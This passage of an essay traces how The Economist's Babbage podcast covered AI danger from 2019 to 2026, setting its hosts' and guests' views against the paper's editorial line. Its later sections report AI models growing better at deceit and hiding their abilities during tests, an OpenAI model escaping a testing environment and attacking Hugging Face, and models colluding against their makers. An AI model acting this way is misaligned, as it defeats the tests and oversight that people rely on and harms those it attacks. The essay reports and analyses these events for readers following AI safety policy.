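That also weakens Cukier's case about jobs. Chace reported that Cukier was increasingly sceptical that machines would ever fully replace people at work. On Digital Disruption, Cukier predicted that almost all jobs would change but that people wouldn't be out of work, because someone would have to supervise the machines. He imagined the cost of diagnosing cancer falling to a penny, with a test every time someone flushed the toilet. Health care might then employ as many people as before, doing different things. This is possible, but it depends on people remaining better than machines at the new tasks.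 One topic on London Futurists was whether steam engines could replace horses without having horse-like legs. Engines replaced most working horses without matching everything a horse can do.

### Fifty years, or two?

Chace thinks most media coverage of AI is poor, but considers The Economist an honourable exception. He writes that for several years after the breakthroughs of 2012, it delighted in sneering at AI hype. By 2023 he could hardly think of an outlet that explained AI better, and he gave Cukier some of the credit. But he complained that it still didn't look more than about five years ahead, and so avoided asking what AGI and superintelligence would mean, or what would happen if machines did nearly all paid work.

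Cukier answered that such things were probably 50 years away and that newspapers hadn't generally looked so far ahead. This seems inconsistent with his view that AGI is unattainable, though he may have been granting the possibility for the sake of argument. He conceded that informed speculation could help readers, since beliefs about the future affect what they study and which careers they choose. Even developments 50 years away could matter to those choices, because a student who picks a degree at 20 may well still be working at 70.

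The Economist had looked far ahead before, in the 2017 Babbage episode "Megatech: Technology in 2050", which Cukier hosted. Newspapers also report regularly on what climate change may do by the end of the century. Those forecasts rest on well-tested physics, and nobody has an equally good theory of machine intelligence, so there is a case for more caution about AI. But *Framers* offers a way to cautiously discuss the future, by imagining alternatives and keeping them within realistic limits. Cukier told INET how much he admired Peter Schwartz, a scenario planner at Shell who had considered the break-up of the Soviet Union when others thought the idea mad.

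The leaders of Google DeepMind now expect AGI soon enough to fall within even a five-year horizon. In October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". He means AGI in the full sense, which is what Cukier called crazy. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate.

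The two forecasts can't simply be averaged because they concern different things, and both come from the same company, which benefits if investors and recruits believe them. But Cukier's 50 years was also a rough guess, made before GPT-4. An editor who gave Hassabis and Legg only a one-in-five chance of being right would still have a strong reason to cover AGI now.

On 4 September 2024, The Economist released *AGI, part one*, a Babbage episode about what AGI means and whether the concept is useful. Jha hosted the episode, the first of two, and Cukier was one of three colleagues who contributed, but the notes don't include his opinion.

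Cukier has since used an example from his time on Babbage to explain how he thinks journalists should treat claims about AI. In 2020 a group of scientists issued the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed general lockdowns during the covid-19 pandemic and proposed protecting only the vulnerable. Much of the media dismissed it at once. The Economist's science team examined the argument point by point and concluded that the plan wouldn't work, and Cukier interviewed people on all sides. He told Digital Disruption that the declaration's supporters were grateful anyway, because The Economist had taken them seriously. He hopes The Economist will examine AI on its merits in the same way. By that standard, a journalist who thinks AGI is impossible should still examine the warnings about it step by step and tell readers which step fails.

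## How did Babbage cover AI danger after Cukier stopped hosting?

Babbage's coverage of AI became far more alarming after Kenneth Cukier stepped down as regular host, but the change took about four years. From 2022 to 2024, Alok Jha's guests mostly disagreed about which dangers deserved attention, and some thought talk of extinction was a distraction. The programme did not devote whole episodes to catastrophe and AI systems escaping human control until 2026.

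### Which danger comes first?

Jha's June 2022 episode on foundation models was much like Cukier's episodes. According to The Economist's notes, his colleague Ludwig Siegele explained why the models might affect the economy as much as electricity had. Cukier's "The promise and peril of AI" had come with the same comparison in 2019. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the new industry forming around the models, and a beatboxer called Reeps One talked about composing with machine learning. Kate Crawford, whom Cukier had interviewed the year before, discussed why the technology was so controversial.

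By March 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users. In The Economist's *Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence?*, Jha and Siegele tried out GPT-4 and gave it something like a Turing test. Gary Marcus then suggested that it was not a very significant step towards AGI, though it would affect everyone's life for good and ill.

Marcus worries more about AI's weaknesses than its power. On another podcast, GZERO Media's *Is ChatGPT all it’s cracked up to be?*, he compared language models to "autocomplete on steroids". They generate likely words, whether or not the result is true, so they can produce falsehoods as fluently as facts, cheaply and in any quantity. That April he and the computer scientist Anka Reuel proposed an international agency for AI in a guest essay for The Economist. The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* likened the idea to the International Atomic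 Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can weigh uranium, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy. An AI agency would do better to monitor the huge data centres companies need to train the models.

Cukier returned later that month to host "How worrying is generative AI?", with only guests from The Economist. Jha's next prominent guests had helped to build the technology.

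One guest was Mustafa Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and was running a start-up, Inflection AI. In the notes for The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on how to prepare for the age of AI*, from September 2023, he predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant and that AI will speed up research on problems from climate change to famine. The dangers mostly involve misuse by bad actors, who could sway elections with disinformation or turn synthetic substances into weapons. AI and biotechnology both make expertise easier to obtain, so an attack that once took a team of specialists might one day take only a few people.

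In his book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes containment, meaning that societies keep the power to limit a technology or shut it down as it spreads. He suggests audits of powerful models, licences for their developers and controls on the supply of advanced chips, which would at least give societies more time.

Fei-Fei Li, who appeared that November, had different priorities. Her research group created ImageNet, a huge database of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in deep learning. In its notes for *Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI*, The Economist said existential fears had dominated the year's debate and presented her view as more nuanced. She wanted people to focus on disinformation, bias and disruption to jobs, and to treat AI as a tool that enhances human abilities. The Economist put this more bluntly on its website, as a case for avoiding "existential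 angst".

Suleyman and Li agree about disinformation, but they would have governments focus on different harms. The other harms Li raises are easier to study. An auditor can check whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark skin, and a statistician can count lost jobs. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI-designed weapon in the same way. But a government can't undo a massacre as it can correct a biased system, so Suleyman has the better case for acting before there is evidence. The two remedies conflict little, since a government can audit recruitment tools and also control chips.

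Neither of them put Stuart Russell's control problem first. In his book, Suleyman even calls the debate over when machines will surpass human intelligence a red herring. On this evidence, loss of control was no more prominent in Jha's 2023 interviews than in 2019, when Cukier had Russell as a guest.

In the December 2023 interview, Daniel Dennett was concerned about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings. (The Economist's listing doesn't name the host.) In The Atlantic that May, he had called for governments to punish the makers of fake people as they punish forgers, and to require watermarks like those on banknotes. He argued that strangers need to trust each other much as they need to trust money, and that enough fakes would destroy that trust. But a forger can use a model without the watermark.

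In January 2024, on a programme that Jha presented, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Sam Altman and Satya Nadella how to make sure AI posed no existential risk. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but he and Nadella were also selling the technology.

Jha hosted two episodes on AGI that September. Guests on the first included the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher Susan Schneider. The second covered the technical and ethical obstacles, with Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker has long argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, while Bengio had come to fear losing control of AI. Yet in the episode notes, The Economist asked how to improve AI models "in order to create a superintelligent world". As in 2019, the notes presented progress as the goal and danger as an obstacle.

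### LeCun against Hinton

In early 2025, Jha interviewed Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. The two disagreed about how much AI systems could already do.

LeCun appeared soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that performed about as well as the best Western ones and cost far less to train. He doubted that such models were the future. According to The Economist, he thought large language models understand too little of the physical world to be the right basis for truly useful assistants, humanoid robots or driverless cars.

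A toddler who can't read knows that a dropped cup will fall, while a language model has learned about cups mostly from sentences. LeCun wants to build a "world model" instead, a system that learns, largely from video, how situations change. It would predict only the features that matter, not the movement of every leaf in the wind. It could then work out the results of each possible action and choose a plan before acting.

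Hinton had been surprised by how fast AI was improving. In The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he is convinced that artificial neural networks can think, reason and understand, and that they could eventually surpass the human brain. He has often explained that a network has to capture something of what a difficult passage means to predict its next word well. He has also explained that digital networks have an advantage in sharing knowledge, because thousands of identical copies can each learn something different and then pool the changes, whereas people have to share what they know slowly, in words.

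Outside Babbage, Hinton and LeCun disagree even more about AI's dangers. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, and he has urged companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. LeCun dismisses existential fears as nonsense and expects engineers to build suitable goals and guardrails into their machines.

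LeCun's technical argument does little to justify his calm, though. If language models can't lead to human-level AI, the danger may be further off. But a machine that predicts the effects of its actions and plans towards a goal is closer than a chatbot to the one Russell worries about. By early 2026, when LeCun returned to the programme, he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, and the other guests included researchers building world models at Google DeepMind and Runway. The mathematical discoveries of that year support Hinton on reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence about the physical world, which was LeCun's main point.

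### From misuse to escape

The Economist's *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*, which Jha hosted on 11 March 2026, followed a quarrel between Anthropic and the American government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all legal purposes. The company refused, partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that AI could one day analyse people's digital footprints. The Economist concluded that America was putting speed ahead of safety.

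Jha's guests were Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung, the director and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, also took part. The notes mention that AI could give bad actors the means to cause destruction, as Suleyman had warned, and that there was growing evidence that models were becoming better at deceit. Deceit makes the first danger harder to manage, because inspectors can't learn what a model is able to do if it hides its abilities, and a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

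Three of the eight episodes that The Economist (2026) released between 11 March and 29 April were about AI, and all three raised questions of danger. Between 2017 and early 2020, roughly one episode in 13 was about AI. The difference is large, although eight weeks is a short period and this one starts with an AI episode.

On 25 March Jha discussed AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine with Shashank Joshi, the defence editor, and James Lawson, a director at the defence company Helsing. Lawson knows the technology well, but his company makes money from it. A remedy like Suleyman's, keeping dangerous tools from bad actors, helps little in these wars because the users are governments. The harder question is how much of the decision to kill they should leave to a machine.

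Two weeks later Jha interviewed Sebastian Mallaby about Demis Hassabis, the subject of Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Cukier had talked to Hassabis about games in 2019. Jha and Mallaby discussed whether Hassabis could still build superintelligence safely after being drawn into a commercial and geopolitical race he had never expected. Mallaby favours regulating AI soon. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he also discussed why Europe would have to follow America's lead and how to talk to China about safety.

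Then, in July, OpenAI admitted that its AI had broken out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The notes for The Economist's episode on this, *OpenAI’s alarming escape*, omit Jha and list Hern last, where the host usually comes. The notes for that summer's episodes on air-conditioning and a narcolepsy drug also list Hern last, so he was probably standing in for Jha. The outside guest on the OpenAI episode was Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

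Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, proposed a much stronger remedy than Suleyman or Li did. He argued that governments should act now, before "another warning shot", to ban companies from building superintelligent AI, whereas the AI Security Institute tests what companies build. A ban has serious problems, because it needs a definition of superintelligence that an inspector could apply before the system exists, and it needs rival countries to comply. But the Hugging Face attack also weakens the case for relying on tests, because the AI escaped during one.

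Jha returned for a follow-up, The Economist's *Anatomy of an AI attack*, with Hern and Nikita Ostrovsky. By then an investigation had found that OpenAI's models had colluded against their makers. In "How to read the AI mind", also from the autumn, Jha went to Berkeley to meet Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research, and Robert Long and Derek Shiller of Eleos AI Research. The episode was about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing by studying the numbers inside it. If it succeeds, inspectors will be able to catch a deceptive model without trusting its answers. It might also help to settle whether models have experiences, which is Eleos's main interest and was Cukier's subject in August 2022.

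### Why did the coverage change?

The contrast with 2019 is clearest in three episodes.

| | The promise and peril of AI | AI catastrophe could be around the corner | OpenAI's alarming escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2019 | March 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| Host | Cukier | Jha | Probably Hern |
| Outside guests | Four academics and entrepreneurs in AI, and an economist | Two heads of a government safety body | The head of a campaign group |
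| Dangers in the notes | Privacy, market concentration, safety, explainability | Destructive misuse, deceptive models | AI that people can't contain |
| Main question | How can AI overcome its challenges and flourish? | Is a catastrophe imminent? | What makes the incidents so worrying, and what do they mean for regulation? |

By 2026 Babbage could devote a whole 47-minute programme to AI safety. The guests sharpen the contrast, since inspectors and campaigners work on AI's dangers for a living. Jha also made hopeful programmes, including one, listed with The Economist's *Babbage trailer*, in which he talked to Hassabis, James Manyika of Google and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna about how AI could speed up science.

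The change of host explains little of this. If Jha were the cause, the tone should have shifted in 2022, but he spent the next two years interviewing people such as Li and Marcus, who played down superintelligence. Hern seems to have hosted one of the most alarming episodes. The same worries also came up on The Economist's daily podcast, which has other presenters. On 16 September 2026, Hern joined Rosie Blau and Jason Palmer on that podcast to discuss whether a pause in AI development was feasible. The episode was titled *The end of the world is AI?*, and its listed topics began with human extinction.

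The Economist's editorial line explains more. Its leaders, the unsigned articles that give the newspaper's opinion, changed a good deal in three years. The one reproduced in The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023) advised readers on "how to worry wisely". It didn't dismiss the worst scenarios, but thought they required a leap from the technology of the day. An Economist article titled *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good* (2025) took a similar view. (It is probably from 2024, despite the date on the surviving copy, because it refers to Britain's AI-safety summit of November 2023 as "last autumn".)

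By March 2026 The Economist no longer considered the risks as theoretical as it once had. Its article *The squabble between America’s government and Anthropic* told readers to be alarmed, because long-feared dangers were "already becoming realities". In April, after Anthropic revealed a powerful model called Mythos, the newspaper's *America wakes up to AI’s dangerous power* (2026) argued that leaving AI companies alone was no longer politically tenable or strategically wise.

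Under both men, Babbage covered the subject within days of these articles. Cukier's "How worrying is generative AI?" came out four days after the 2023 leader. Jha's programme on catastrophe came out six days after the March 2026 leader and linked to it in the notes. Anthropic sponsors The Economist's "Insider" shows, as the March leader disclosed, and was a party to the dispute that leader covered. But sponsorship can't account for similar warnings elsewhere. *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), a September column in The Irish Times, backed slower innovation when leading figures in the AI industry were also asking for it.

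The remaining explanation, the technology, is the best of the three because it also accounts for much of the change in the editorial line. When Russell appeared in 2019, a machine that resisted its makers was a thought experiment. In 2026 journalists could report an attack, name a victim and cite a company's admission. The argument had changed much less than the evidence, so a programme that waited for incidents was bound to take it up late. By September The Economist had moved on to the politics. In an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026), it judged safer AI technically feasible but found American companies at odds with their government, and America at odds with China.
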